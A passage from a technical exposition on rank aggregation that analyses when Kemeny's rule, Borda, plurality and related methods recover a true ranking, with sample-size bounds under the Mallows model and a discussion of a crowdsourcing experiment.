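For small h, most of the improvement comes from the leading factor of 1/2. The exponent makes a large difference only when the judges are good. As h approaches 1/2, every judge becomes almost perfect and α grows without limit, while 2h² never exceeds 1/2.

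No bound that depends only on h can have a larger exponent than α, because if m is even and p = 1/2 + h, the probability of a tie on the pair is at least (1 − 4h²)^(m/2)/(m + 1), which falls at the same exponential rate.

Korba, Clémençon and Sibony (2018), in the slides *Ranking Median Regression*, state the failure bound n(n − 1)/4 · exp(−αm) for every m, but it can be too small when m is even, because the rankings can then tie on a pair of items. With two items, two rankings and p = 0.6, the true order is the unique Kemeny ranking only if both rankings are right. This has probability 0.36, whereas the stated bound would guarantee at least 0.52. Replacing n(n − 1)/4 with n(n − 1)/2 makes the bound valid for every m.

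### When a majority is wrong but the ranking is right

Positive h is sufficient for recovery, but it isn't necessary. To find the exact condition, let r be the true ranking and s any other ranking. Moving from r to s changes the expected distance only on the pairs that s reverses:

```
expected distance of s − expected distance of r
    = sum of (2·p_ij − 1) over the pairs that r orders i before j and s reverses
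```

This is positive exactly when the average of p_ij over the reversed pairs is above 1/2. The Kemeny ranking therefore converges to r if and only if this condition holds for every other ranking, which means that r alone has the smallest expected distance. Positive h is a stronger condition because it requires every p_ij to be above 1/2.

We can prove sufficiency as in the recovery theorem, but comparing rankings instead of pairs. For each ranking s other than r, we score each observed ranking by the share of pairs ordered differently by r and s on which it agrees with r. This score lies between 0 and 1, and we write its expectation as 1/2 + h_s, where h_s is positive. The total distance of s is no larger than that of r only if the average score is at most 1/2, which has probability at most exp(−2m·h_s²) by Hoeffding's inequality. The sum of these bounds over the n! − 1 other rankings tends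 to 0 as m grows.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose first that some s has an average p_ij below 1/2. Then s has a smaller expected distance than r, and the probability that its total distance in the data is smaller tends to 1. If the average is exactly 1/2, the difference between the two totals has expectation zero. Either r and s tie in every sample, or, by the central limit theorem, the probability that r has the smaller total tends to 1/2. In all of these cases, the probability that r is the unique Kemeny ranking does not tend to 1.

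Here is an example in which h is negative and Kemeny's rule still recovers the true order. Let the truth be a, b, c, and let judges report the six rankings with these probabilities:

| Reported ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.35 |
| b, c, a | 0.25 |
| c, a, b | 0.25 |
| a, c, b | 0.05 |
| b, a, c | 0.05 |
| c, b, a | 0.05 |

Then p_ab and p_bc are both 0.65, but p_ac is 0.45, so h is −0.05. In a large sample, the majorities almost certainly form a cycle: a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The majority on a and c is wrong, and more data make this error more likely. The expected distances are as follows.

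| Candidate | Expected distance | Average p_ij over the reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.25 | (none reversed) |
| b, c, a | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| c, a, b | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| b, a, c | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| a, c, b | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| c, b, a | 1.75 | 0.583 |

The true ranking is the only one with the lowest expected distance, 1.25, so the Kemeny ranking converges to it. Putting c before a would reverse at least one of the two stronger majorities. The sum of the exp(−2m·h_s²) terms falls to 5 per cent at 738 rankings, but by a normal approximation the number actually needed is about 260.

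Copeland's method doesn't recover this order, because in a large sample each item almost certainly has one pairwise win and all three tie. Borda's rule recovers it, with expected scores of 1.10 for a, 1.00 for b and 0.90 for c.

### Neighbours in the true order

In the example, the majority was wrong about the pair at the two ends of the ranking. When Kemeny's rule recovers the true ranking r, a wrong majority can persist only for pairs with at least one item between them. To see why, suppose that i comes immediately before j in r, and let s be r with these two items exchanged. Then s reverses only this pair, so the condition for recovery becomes p_ij > 1/2. The majorities on all n − 1 neighbouring pairs must therefore be right in the long run.

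With three items, exact recovery of the order a, b, c requires a ranking to put even the end pair, a and c, in the right order with probability above 1/3. Recovery requires p_ab + p_ac > 1 and p_ac + p_bc > 1. Each ranking also satisfies at most two of "a before b", "b before c" and "c before a", so p_ab + p_bc + p_ca is at most 2. Combining the three inequalities gives p_ac > 1/3. The limiting value of 1/3 occurs when the rankings are split evenly among abc, bca and cab, in which case these three orders tie.

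The same exchange works on the observed counts, so the true ranking can be the unique Kemeny ranking of a sample only if a strict majority orders each pair of its neighbours correctly. This gives a lower limit on the number of rankings needed. For Condorcet's voters with ten items and p = 0.6, the nine neighbouring majorities are independent, and they are all correct with probability 0.95 only when m is at least about 155. About 230 voters make all 45 majorities correct with the same probability. The true requirement for 95 per cent therefore lies between 155 and 230, well below the 341 from the general formula. The lower limit also shows that some noise models require the formula's logarithmic growth with n, because the number of independent neighbouring pairs that must all be ordered correctly grows with n.

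### Stochastic transitivity

Korba and colleagues state their conditions without reference to a true ranking. They require stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles among the pairwise probabilities. They also require every p_ij to differ from 1/2 by at least some positive h, a low-noise condition they borrow from the theory of binary classification. Together these conditions imply that the distribution has a Condorcet order whose smallest margin is at least h. Their conditions are the same as ours if that order is the true one. Otherwise, their theorem still guarantees fast convergence, but to the wrong ranking.

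Psychologists used transitivity conditions well before machine learning researchers studied ranking. Achab, Korba and Clémençon (2018), in *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking*, trace the conditions to work by Davidson and Marschak in 1959 and Fishburn in 1973. They also define a strong version, which requires p_ik to be at least as large as both p_ij and p_jk whenever those two are at least 1/2. Any two items are then at least as easy to tell apart as each neighbouring pair between them in the order. To find h, it is therefore enough to take the smallest margin among the n − 1 neighbouring pairs.

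The Plackett–Luce model satisfies the strong version. For example, if a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then p_ab and p_bc are both 2/3 and p_ac is 4/5. The Mallows model also satisfies it, with a margin that depends on how quickly a ranking's probability falls with its distance from the true order. The eleven rankings from Caragiannis and colleagues, treated as a distribution, satisfy only the weak version, because p_ac is 6/11, which is lower than p_bc at 9/11.

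Transitivity also makes the computation easy. When the majorities in the data form an order, Copeland's method finds it in time proportional to m·n(n − 1)/2. Kemeny aggregation is NP-hard in general, but Korba and colleagues point out that Copeland's method gives the exact answer with high probability under their conditions. In *Ranking Median Regression*, Clémençon, Korba and Sibony (2017) suggest using the Borda count as an approximation when the majorities in a sample don't form an order.

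### Conditions for other methods

Strong transitivity matters more for Borda's rule than for Kemeny's. Achab and colleagues give an equivalent definition: if p_ij is at least 1/2, then p_ik is at least p_jk for every third item k. So if p_ij is above 1/2, item i does at least as well as j against every other item and ranks above j more often than not, which gives i a higher expected Borda score. Borda's rule therefore converges to the right order whenever strong transitivity holds, h is positive and the rankings are independent. With only weak transitivity it can fail, as it does on the eleven-ranking distribution.

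Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, work out such conditions for several methods that use pairwise comparisons. The methods need successively weaker assumptions:

- Rank centrality orders items by how often a random walk visits them when it tends to move from losers to winners. HodgeRank fits scores to the pairwise results by least squares. Rajkumar and Agarwal prove that both converge to an optimal ranking when the probabilities have the Bradley–Terry–Luce form w_i/(w_i + w_j).
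- A version of Borda's rule, and maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, need only what they call a low-noise condition. This requires that whenever p_ij is above 1/2, i also has a larger sum of pairwise probabilities than j. So the maximum likelihood estimate can order the items correctly even when its model is false.
- A method of their own, based on support vector machines, needs only that some weighted sum of the pairwise probabilities puts the items in the right order.

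The eleven-ranking distribution violates their low-noise condition, which differs from Korba and colleagues' condition of the same name. Item a beats b with probability 6/11, but a's sum is only 12/11, while b's is 14/11.

### Guarantees without a margin

If h is tiny, the sample sizes above are too large to be practical. With ten items and h = 0.001, the formula gives about 3.4 million rankings. But when two items are that close, putting them in the wrong order may hardly matter. Korba and colleagues therefore also study a softer measure of error, the excess expected distance, which is the expected distance of the chosen ranking minus the smallest expected distance of any ranking. If the distribution is stochastically transitive, the excess is the sum of 2·|p_ij − 1/2| over the pairs that the chosen ranking orders against the probabilities, so mistakes on pairs with p_ij near 1/2 add little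 to it.

For any distribution at all, even one with cycles, they prove that

```
expected excess ≤ n(n − 1)/(2√m)
```

The bound holds because the average distances of all candidates are close to their expected distances at once. For every candidate, the two differ by at most the sum of |N_ij/m − p_ij| over all pairs. Since the Kemeny ranking has the smallest average distance, its excess is at most twice this sum. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 terms has an expectation of at most 1/(2√m), the largest possible standard deviation of N_ij/m, which gives the bound. A similar bound holds with high probability. With ten items and 1,000 rankings, the expected excess is at most about 1.4 pairwise disagreements, and with probability 95 per cent the excess is at most about 5.5.

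The 1/√m rate can't be improved without further assumptions, because Korba and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. An example with two items shows why. If p_ab is 0.55 and we have 100 rankings, the majority is wrong about 16 per cent of the time (splitting ties at random). A wrong order has an excess of 0.1, so the expected excess is about 0.016. With 10,000 rankings, errors become very rare for this distribution, but if p_ab is 0.505, the majority is still wrong about 16 per cent of the time, with an excess of 0.01. In these hard cases, a hundred times as many rankings reduce the expected excess only by a factor of ten.

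With transitivity and a margin of at least h, the bound becomes exponential:

```
expected excess ≤ n²(n − 1)²/8 · exp(−αm)
```

This is the failure probability, n(n − 1)/4 · exp(−αm), multiplied by the largest possible excess, n(n − 1)/2. For ten items and h = 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Rankings | General bound | Bound with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 131 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
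| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.0000014 |

At 100 rankings the bound with a margin is worthless because it exceeds 45, and no ranking of ten items can have an excess above that. It becomes tighter than the general bound just before 300 rankings and stays tighter after that. Clémençon and Irurozki describe the fast rate as of order 1/m, which is true but greatly understates the 2017 result.

The expected excess falls exponentially for any single fixed distribution, because there are only finitely many rankings and each suboptimal one is worse by a fixed amount. For instance, the cyclic example with p_ac = 0.45 isn't transitive, yet its failure probability is below 5·exp(−0.005m). Korba and colleagues write that they fully characterise the situations with exponential convergence, which is too strong if it means that transitivity is necessary. Transitivity and the margin give a rate that depends only on n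 and h, so it holds for a whole class of distributions. The 1/√m bound describes the worst distribution at each sample size, and that distribution changes as m grows.

### If there is no true ranking

When there is no true ranking, the Kemeny ranking still estimates the ranking with the smallest expected Kendall tau distance to a random draw from the population. Achab and colleagues describe this ranking as the closest single-ranking summary of the whole distribution. They measure closeness by how far probability must move between rankings, multiplying the amount moved by the Kendall tau distance it travels. When all the probability moves onto one ranking, the total equals that ranking's expected distance to a random draw.

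How well a single ranking summarises the population depends on how spread out the population is. The smallest expected distance can be as hard to find as the Kemeny ranking, but Clémençon and colleagues give a substitute that needs no optimisation, which is the sum of p_ij(1 − p_ij) over all pairs. This sum is half the expected distance between two independent rankings, and the smallest expected distance always lies between the sum and twice the sum. In the cyclic example the sum is 0.70, so the smallest expected distance must lie between 0.70 and 1.41, and its actual value is 1.25.

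A single ranking can be nearly useless as a summary of a mixed population. If half the people rank the items in one order and half in the exact reverse, every p_ij is 1/2, and all n! rankings have the same expected distance. Clémençon and Irurozki propose a summary called a consensus ranking distribution. They divide the set of all rankings into cells, find a Kemeny ranking for each cell, and weight it by the cell's probability. The error from replacing the population with this summary is at most the weighted average of the smallest expected distances within the cells. In the half-and-half population, putting each order in its own cell reduces the error to zero.

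They build a decision tree to find the cells. Each step splits a cell by whether a ranking puts item i before item j, using the pair that leaves the least spread within the two new cells. The algorithm stops when the spread in every cell is below a threshold. In one simulation they drew rankings of 50 items from a mixture of eight tightly clustered populations. The spread within cells fell as the tree grew and then levelled off, and the start of the plateau gave the correct number of clusters.

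A consensus ranking distribution has several central rankings, and their weights show only how common each kind of opinion is. The ranking with the largest weight may not be the true order. If one group of judges is right and a larger group shares a mistake, the mistaken ranking gets the larger weight.

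## The Mallows model: how many rankings are needed

The recovery theorem gives a sample size only if we know the pairwise margin h. In the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, a single number determines h. The model is so widely used that some researchers call it the normal distribution for rankings. If d is the number of pairwise disagreements between a noisy ranking and the true one, then

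```
probability of the noisy ranking = phi^d / Z
```

The dispersion parameter phi lies between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If phi is close to 0, nearly every ranking drawn from the model matches the true one, and if phi is 1, all n! rankings are equally likely.

Condorcet's voters follow the Mallows model if they discard cyclic judgments and start again. If a voter judges each of the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs correctly with probability p, a particular set of judgments with d errors has probability p^(N − d)·(1 − p)^d, which equals p^N·phi^d with phi = (1 − p)/p. Starting again after a cycle multiplies the probability of every acyclic set by the same factor, so these probabilities remain proportional to phi^d, as in the Mallows model. The table shows this for three items with true order a, b, c, p = 0.6 and phi = 2/3.

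| Ranking | Disagreements | Probability on the first attempt | Mallows probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.216 | 0.284 |
| a, c, b and b, a, c | 1 | 0.144 each | 0.189 each |
| b, c, a and c, a, b | 2 | 0.096 each | 0.126 each |
| c, b, a | 3 | 0.064 | 0.084 |

This method is impractical for long rankings, because even with ten items and p = 0.6, only about one attempt in 2.3 million is free of cycles. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) describes a faster method called repeated insertion, which adds the items to a list one at a time, in their true order. The k-th item starts at the bottom and moves up past j of the k − 1 items already there with probability proportional to phi^j. Each item it passes adds one disagreement, so the finished list has probability phi^d/Z, where Z is the product of the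 sums 1 + phi + … + phi^(k − 1) for k from 1 to n.

### The pairwise margin

Discarding cycles changes a voter's accuracy, so we can't assume that each pair is still right with probability p. Caragiannis and colleagues find the margin by an exchange argument. Suppose i truly precedes j, and take any ranking that puts i before j. Swapping the two items makes their order wrong, which adds one disagreement with the true order. Any item k between them in the ranking also changes its order with both. If k is between them in the true order too, this adds two more disagreements. Otherwise, one change corrects an error and the other makes one, so they cancel.

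The exchange therefore adds at least one disagreement, and exactly one if i and j are neighbours in the true order. It matches every ranking that has i before j with one that has j before i, and the second is at most phi times as probable as the first. Adding over all rankings gives p_ji ≤ phi·p_ij. Since p_ij + p_ji = 1,

```
p_ij ≥ 1/(1 + phi) = p,   with equality for true neighbours
```

So h = p − 1/2, as for Condorcet's original voters. Pairs further apart are easier. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, quote an exact formula for two items k places apart:

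```
q(k) = (1 − (1 − phi)·k·phi^k / (1 − phi^k)) / (1 − phi^(k + 1))
```

They introduce q(k) as the probability that the two items swap, but it is the probability that they keep their true order, since k = 1 gives 1/(1 + phi) = p. For p = 0.6 the values are:

| Places apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right order | 0.600 | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.819 | 0.936 |

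### How many rankings are enough

The sample sizes from the recovery theorem apply here with h = p − 1/2. At p = 0.6 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, they are 341 rankings for 10 items and 576 for 100. For a fixed phi, they grow only with the logarithm of the ratio of n to the failure probability.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth, but the constant in their proof is too small. They score each ranking +1 if it orders the pair correctly and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected average score is at least 2h. Hoeffding's inequality for scores in an interval of length 2 bounds the chance of a wrong or tied majority by exp(−2m(2h)²/4) = exp(−2mh²), the same bound as in the recovery theorem. They instead use the version for an interval of length 1 and get exp(−8mh²). Their formula would make 96 rankings enough for ten items at p = 0.6, but no method can manage with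 so few, as we'll see below. The error doesn't affect the logarithmic order.

When the noise is low, even the corrected bound guarantees a high probability of recovering the true ranking from a small sample. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports simulations with 8 items, 50 rankings and phi = 0.3 (so p is about 0.77), in which Kemeny's rule found the true ranking every time. For these values, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 98 per cent.

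### Why no other rule needs fewer

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that under Mallows noise no rule needs fewer rankings than Kemeny's, if Kemeny's rule breaks ties uniformly at random. They judge a rule by its accuracy for the true ranking on which it does worst. Kemeny's rule is a maximum likelihood rule under this model, so it has the highest accuracy averaged over all possible true rankings. Renaming the items changes neither the Mallows model nor Kemeny's rule, so the rule is equally accurate for every true ranking. A rule with a better worst case would therefore also have a better average, which is impossible.

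Without symmetry, a maximum likelihood rule can do badly in the worst case. In their example there are three possible truths and four possible observations. Each observation is more probable under one of the other truths than under the first, so the maximum likelihood rule never returns the first truth, and the rule's worst-case accuracy is zero. A rule that returns the first truth after one of the four observations does better.

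They also prove a lower bound for every rule. Suppose r is the true ranking, and let s be r with two neighbours exchanged. The distances from any observed ranking to r and to s differ by at most 1, so any set of m rankings is at least phi^m times as probable under r as under s. A rule that finds s with probability at least 1 − δ when s is true must therefore return s by mistake with probability at least phi^m·(1 − δ) when r is true. There are n − 1 such rankings s, and the rule can return only one at a time, so

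```
(n − 1) · phi^m · (1 − δ) ≤ δ
m ≥ ln( (n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ ) / ln(1/phi)
```

This lower bound also grows with the logarithm of n/δ, so no rule can improve on that rate of growth. But for p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05 it gives only 13 rankings for 10 items and 19 for 100. The bound is weak because the factor phi^m is reached only when all m rankings put the pair in the wrong order, and a rule can fail when slightly more than half do.

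Kemeny's optimality gives a much better lower limit. Suppose the items are paired in their true order, first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Exchanging the two items of a pair in a ranking changes its number of disagreements with the true order by exactly one and does not affect the order within the other pairs. In the Mallows model, judgments on these pairs are therefore independent, and each is right with probability p. Kemeny's rule needs the majority to be right on every pair (after a tie it has at most an even chance). With ten items there are five pairs, and about 130 rankings are needed for a 95 per cent chance that all five majorities are right. No rule needs fewer rankings than Kemeny's, so this limit applies to every rule.

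In the other direction, we can replace Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities, using each pair's own q(k), and add up the error probabilities. For p = 0.6 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, this gives the following results.

| Items | Lower bound of Caragiannis and colleagues | Limit from separate neighbouring pairs | Enough by exact probabilities | Enough by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
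| 10 | 13 | about 130 | about 160 | 341 |
| 100 | 19 | about 230 | about 270 | 576 |

The gap between the published bounds widens as p approaches 1/2, because the upper bound grows like 1/h² and the lower bound only like 1/h. The case of two items shows that the upper bound has the right growth. With two items and p = 0.51, majority vote needs about 6,800 rankings and no rule can do better, but the lower bound is only 74.

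All these figures assume that we know phi. In practice we'd have to estimate it from the same rankings, for example by fitting the model after finding the Kemeny ranking. Estimating phi is easier than finding the true ranking. *Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* (2019) shows that a single noisy ranking is enough to estimate phi if the true ranking is known.

### What happens as the list gets longer

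Going from 10 items to 100 takes fewer than twice as many rankings because a fixed phi keeps neighbours equally easy to tell apart however long the list is. Boehmer and colleagues show that, with phi fixed, the expected number of disagreements grows at most in proportion to n, while the number of pairs grows like n². At p = 0.6, a noisy ranking has about 26 per cent of pairs in the wrong order with 10 items, but about 4 per cent with 100.

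Whether this is realistic depends on where the extra items come from. If we add ever worse essays to a list of ten, the first ten stay as easy to compare as before. If the new essays are of random quality, they fall between the existing ones, and neighbours become harder to tell apart. Boehmer and colleagues find that the real data they examined look more like the second case. They recommend a normalised version of the model, which keeps the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs fixed and lets phi rise with n.

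In the normalised model, 1 − phi shrinks roughly like 1/n, and so does h, so the number of rankings needed grows like n²·ln n rather than ln n. If we keep the share of wrong pairs at 26 per cent, p falls from 0.6 with 10 items to about 0.513 with 100, and the Hoeffding figure for 100 items rises from 576 to about 33,500. The logarithmic theorem is correct, but it poorly predicts how many rankings are needed when someone adds more items of similar quality to a real list.

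Few people will rank 100 items. In *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020) let each judge rank only a subset, with Mallows noise on that subset. Two items at opposite ends of the full order may then be neighbours in the subset, and the judge orders them correctly with probability only p. This probability is never below p for any pair, so the earlier argument still works if enough judges rank each pair. If every pair appears in at least a share s of the rankings, the Hoeffding figure divided by s gives a sufficient number of rankings. With ten items, p = 0.6 and every pair in half of the rankings, that number is 682. Fotakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same logarithmic growth for s up to 1/2, so for a fixed phi the number of comparisons per pair can't grow more slowly.

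### Plurality

Some familiar rules do far worse than Kemeny's. Plurality orders the items by how often they come first. Under Mallows noise, each item comes first phi times as often as the one just above it in the true order:

```
probability that the item in true position i comes first
    = phi^(i − 1) / (1 + phi + … + phi^(n − 1))
```

Items near the bottom almost never come first, so plurality has little data for ordering them. With ten items and p = 0.6, the last two come first in 1.3 and 0.9 per cent of rankings. By a normal approximation, plurality needs about 3,800 rankings for a 95 per cent chance of putting all ten items in the right order, while Kemeny's rule needs about 160.

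The number of rankings plurality needs grows exponentially with n. If neither of the last two items ever comes first, the first-place votes are equally probable whichever of the two is better, so plurality cannot order them better than chance. Caragiannis and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound of order (1/phi)^n. For 100 items at p = 0.6, their argument shows that plurality needs more than 10^17 rankings. Plurality is still statistically consistent under Mallows noise, because the expected first-place counts are in the right order.

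The veto rule, which orders items by how rarely they come last, orders the bottom items well but is as bad as plurality in the middle. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* shows that if each voter approves their top k items, the number of votes needed is exponential for every fixed k. It is only polynomial if each voter approves a random number of their top items, because different voters then provide information about different parts of the order.

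### Borda

Borda's rule uses every position, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that on the order of n²·ln(n/δ) rankings are enough for it. The factor n² comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to scores that could in principle range over the whole list.

Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024) remove this factor in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, proving that for a fixed phi, Borda's rule also needs only on the order of ln(n/δ) rankings. The main step is to show that an item lands t places from its true position, in either direction, with probability at most 2·phi^t. Large displacements are therefore rare, and the typical displacement doesn't grow with the length of the list. They overlook the earlier bound when they call theirs the first rigorous analysis of Borda's rule under this model.

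The new bound improves on the older one only for very long lists, because its constant is so large. At p = 0.6 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the older bound gives about 38,000 rankings for ten items and the new one gives about 89 million. The new bound is smaller only for lists of more than about 470 items. Both bounds are far above the number of rankings Borda's rule needs for ten items, estimated at a few hundred using a normal approximation.

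Borda's rule still needs more rankings than Kemeny's. We saw that swapping two items that are adjacent in the true order changes a ranking's number of disagreements with that order by exactly one, however far apart the ranking puts them. So the size of the gap carries no information about whether the ranking has them in the right order. But Borda's rule gives a ranking that puts them five places apart five times the weight of one that puts them side by side. With ten items and p = 0.6, it needs about one and a half times as many rankings as a majority vote to order the top two items equally reliably.

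### Majority-following and position-following rules

Caragiannis and colleagues sort the common methods into two families. One consists of majority-following rules, which return the Condorcet order whenever there is one. Kemeny's rule, Copeland's method and ranked pairs all belong to this family. The recovery theorem and the sample sizes based on it apply to every rule in the family.

The other family, the position-following rules, is based on the positions of items. Item i dominates item j if, for every k from 1 to n − 1, more rankings have i among their first k places than have j there. If dominance puts all the items in order, a position-following rule returns that order. This family includes Borda, plurality and every other method that awards points by position. It also includes Bucklin's rule, which ranks an item by the smallest k for which a majority of rankings have it among their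 first k places.

No rule can belong to both families, as the eleven rankings from the first section prove (four are a, b, c; two are b, a, c; three are b, c, a; and two are c, a, b). The positions of a, b and c in these rankings are as follows.

| Item | Rankings with the item first | Rankings with the item in the first two places |
|---|---|---|
| b | 5 | 9 |
| a | 4 | 8 |
| c | 2 | 5 |

Item b dominates a, and a dominates c, so every position-following rule must return b, a, c. But the Condorcet order is a, b, c, so every majority-following rule must return that order.

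Under Mallows noise, the votes are slightly more likely if the true order is a, b, c, the majority-following answer, than if it is b, a, c. The total distances are 12 for a, b, c and 13 for b, a, c, so the likelihood ratio is 1/phi, or 1.5 at p = 0.6. At that value of p, if all six orders were equally likely beforehand, a, b, c would have a 45 per cent chance of being the true order and b, a, c a 30 per cent chance.

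Such conflicts disappear in large samples from the Mallows model, because both families converge to the true ranking. Majority-following rules do so because h > 0. For position-following rules, we can reuse the exchange argument. Let i truly precede j. Exchanging i and j pairs the rankings that have i but not j in the first k places one to one with those that have j but not i, and the second ranking in each pair is less probable. So i is more likely than j to be in the first k places, for every k. With three items and p = 0.6, for example, a, b and c come first with probabilities 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and are in the first two places with probabilities 0.79, 0.68 and 0.53.

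### Noise that falls with distance in other ways

Real errors are unlikely to follow the formula phi^d exactly, so Caragiannis and colleagues consider a broader class of noise models. They call a noise model monotonic in a distance if rankings closer to the truth are always more probable and rankings equally far from it are equally probable. The Mallows model is one of many that are monotonic in the Kendall tau distance.

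Both families converge for all of these models, since the exchange argument needs only that an extra disagreement makes a ranking less probable. However, no single sample size is enough for all of them, because the probabilities can fall so slowly with distance that h is arbitrarily close to 0.

Other distances are less convenient. The footrule distance adds up how many places each item has moved, and the maximum displacement is the largest of these moves. If the true order is a, b, c, exchanging b and c in the ranking b, c, a puts that pair in the wrong order but leaves the footrule distance at 4 and the maximum displacement at 2. So for these distances we need a weaker condition than the one the Kendall tau distance satisfies.

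That condition is majority concentricity. A distance is majority-concentric if, for every ranking r and every pair i, j that r orders i before j, at least half of the rankings within any given distance of r also put i before j. All majority-following rules converge for every noise model that is monotonic in a given distance if and only if that distance is majority-concentric.

To prove the "if" half, suppose the true ranking r puts i before j. Make two lists, one of the rankings that put i before j and one of those that put j before i, each ordered from nearest to r to furthest. By majority concentricity, the k-th ranking in the second list is never closer to r than the k-th in the first, so it is never more probable. The first list starts with r, which is strictly more probable than its counterpart. Summing over both lists gives p_ij > 1/2 for every such pair, so h is positive and the recovery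 theorem applies. The footrule and the maximum displacement are both majority-concentric, so Kemeny's rule also converges for noise based on either distance.

The "only if" half shows that if a distance isn't majority-concentric, some majority-following rule fails, but that rule need not be Kemeny's. For any such distance, Caragiannis and colleagues construct a monotonic noise model in which p_ij is below 1/2 for some pair, and a majority-following rule that gets this pair wrong whenever there is no Condorcet order.

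Here is a distance that isn't majority-concentric but on which Kemeny's rule always succeeds. For three items, let two rankings be at distance 1 if one is a rotation of the other (as b, c, a is of a, b, c), and at distance 2 if they differ in any other way. Within distance 1 of a, b, c there are three rankings, and two of them put c before a, which violates the condition. Now give the true ranking probability x, each rotation y and each other ranking z, with x > y > z. Then

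```
p_ab − p_ba = p_bc − p_cb = x − z
p_ac − p_ca = x + z − 2y
```

The last difference can be negative, but an order that puts c before a must also reverse at least one of the other two pairs. Reversing a and c and one other pair raises the expected distance by 2(x − y), which is positive. Reversing all three pairs raises it by 3x − 2y − z, which is also positive. The true ranking therefore always has the smallest expected distance. The cyclic example in the previous section, with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, is a noise model of this kind, and Copeland's method, a majority-following rule, fails on it.

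Kemeny's rule fails for some other distances. Suppose the true ranking is a, b, c, with probability 0.28. The two rankings closest to it are b, a, c and c, b, a, with probability 0.24 each, and the other three have probability 0.08 each. Then b comes before a with probability 0.56. Because a and b are neighbours in the true ranking, Kemeny's rule can't recover that ranking.

Position-following rules have a similar theorem, with a condition on how often items appear in the first k places. The Hamming and Cayley distances both violate this condition. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two rankings differ, and the Cayley distance counts the fewest swaps of any two items, adjacent or not, that turn one ranking into the other. If the true order of three items is a, b, c, then b and c are equally likely to come first under either distance, so plurality can't separate them. Kemeny's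 rule still converges in this three-item case, because every p_ij with i truly before j is above 1/2.

The right distance may also vary from one subject to another. In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025) replace the Kendall tau distance with the sum of each item's displacement raised to a power alpha, and estimate alpha from the data. Their estimates from rankings of American college teams were about 1.09 for basketball and 0.44 for football. A lower alpha makes large displacements relatively more probable, which fits their observation that big upsets are more common in football.

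For alpha of 1 or more, exchanging a correctly ordered pair never brings a ranking closer to the truth, so h is positive and Kemeny's rule converges. Below 1 this argument fails. With alpha = 0.44 and true order a, b, c, moving from c, a, b to c, b, a reduces the distance to the truth from 3.4 to 2.7, although it adds a pairwise error. Alimohammadi and Asgari use a different estimator, the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the data, and prove that it converges. Their bound on its failure probability, n!·exp(−m/(3n⁴)), can't hold at every noise level, because it doesn't depend on how noisy the rankings are, and no estimator could recover the true order that fast from nearly random rankings.

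### How people's rankings compare

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, tested these rules on rankings made by people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, ten cents for each ranking of four items. The researchers knew the true order and could control how hard it was to see.

In one task, workers ordered four sliding-tile puzzles by the smallest number of moves needed to solve them. The easiest puzzles needed 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves, and the hardest needed 11, 14, 17 and 20. In the other task, workers ordered four pictures by the number of dots. The first picture had 200 dots, and each later one had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before, depending on the difficulty level. Each task had four difficulty levels, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings per set, or about 3,200 rankings per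 task. Mao and colleagues then applied each rule to random samples of ten rankings of the same set.

For comparison, they simulated 100,000 sets of ten rankings of four items at each noise level, using the Mallows model and a model with normally distributed errors. They compared Kemeny's rule with Borda, plurality, maximin (which scores an item by its worst pairwise result) and a statistical fit of the normal-error model.

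| Measure | Simulated rankings | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best item | Plurality was consistently worst | Borda was among the worst, and plurality never was |
| Pairwise errors in the whole ranking | Plurality and maximin did badly; Borda was usually best, with Kemeny slightly ahead under Mallows noise for p above 0.6 | Plurality and maximin did badly; Kemeny, Borda and the normal-error fit had no clear winner |

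On the human rankings, the rules averaged about 0.6 to 1.8 errors on the six pairs. Kemeny's rule was among the better methods for recovering the whole order, but it had no clear advantage over Borda's, which is much easier to compute.

The simulations are consistent with the theorem that Kemeny's rule is optimal under Mallows noise. The theorem concerns the chance of getting the entire ranking right, while Mao and colleagues counted pairwise errors. A rule can get the entire ranking right less often and still make fewer pairwise errors on average. The difference between the two measures matters most in small, noisy samples, where no rule is likely to find the exact order.

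Mao and colleagues conclude that human errors differ from those in the standard models. They infer this from how well the rules performed, mainly from plurality's unexpected success at finding the best item, and not from fitting the Mallows model to the votes. For the puzzles, this is probably because workers put in very different amounts of effort. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, some used pencil and paper or built a physical copy, and a few wrote programs to solve them. The result for the dots is more surprising, because workers mostly had to judge by eye and should have been about equally accurate.

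The experiment provides little evidence about convergence. With four items and p = 0.6, the Hoeffding formula requires 240 rankings, but each test used only ten. About 20 people ranked each set, which is also too few to check whether the majorities would settle on the true order.

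## Partly correct rankings from a shuffled list

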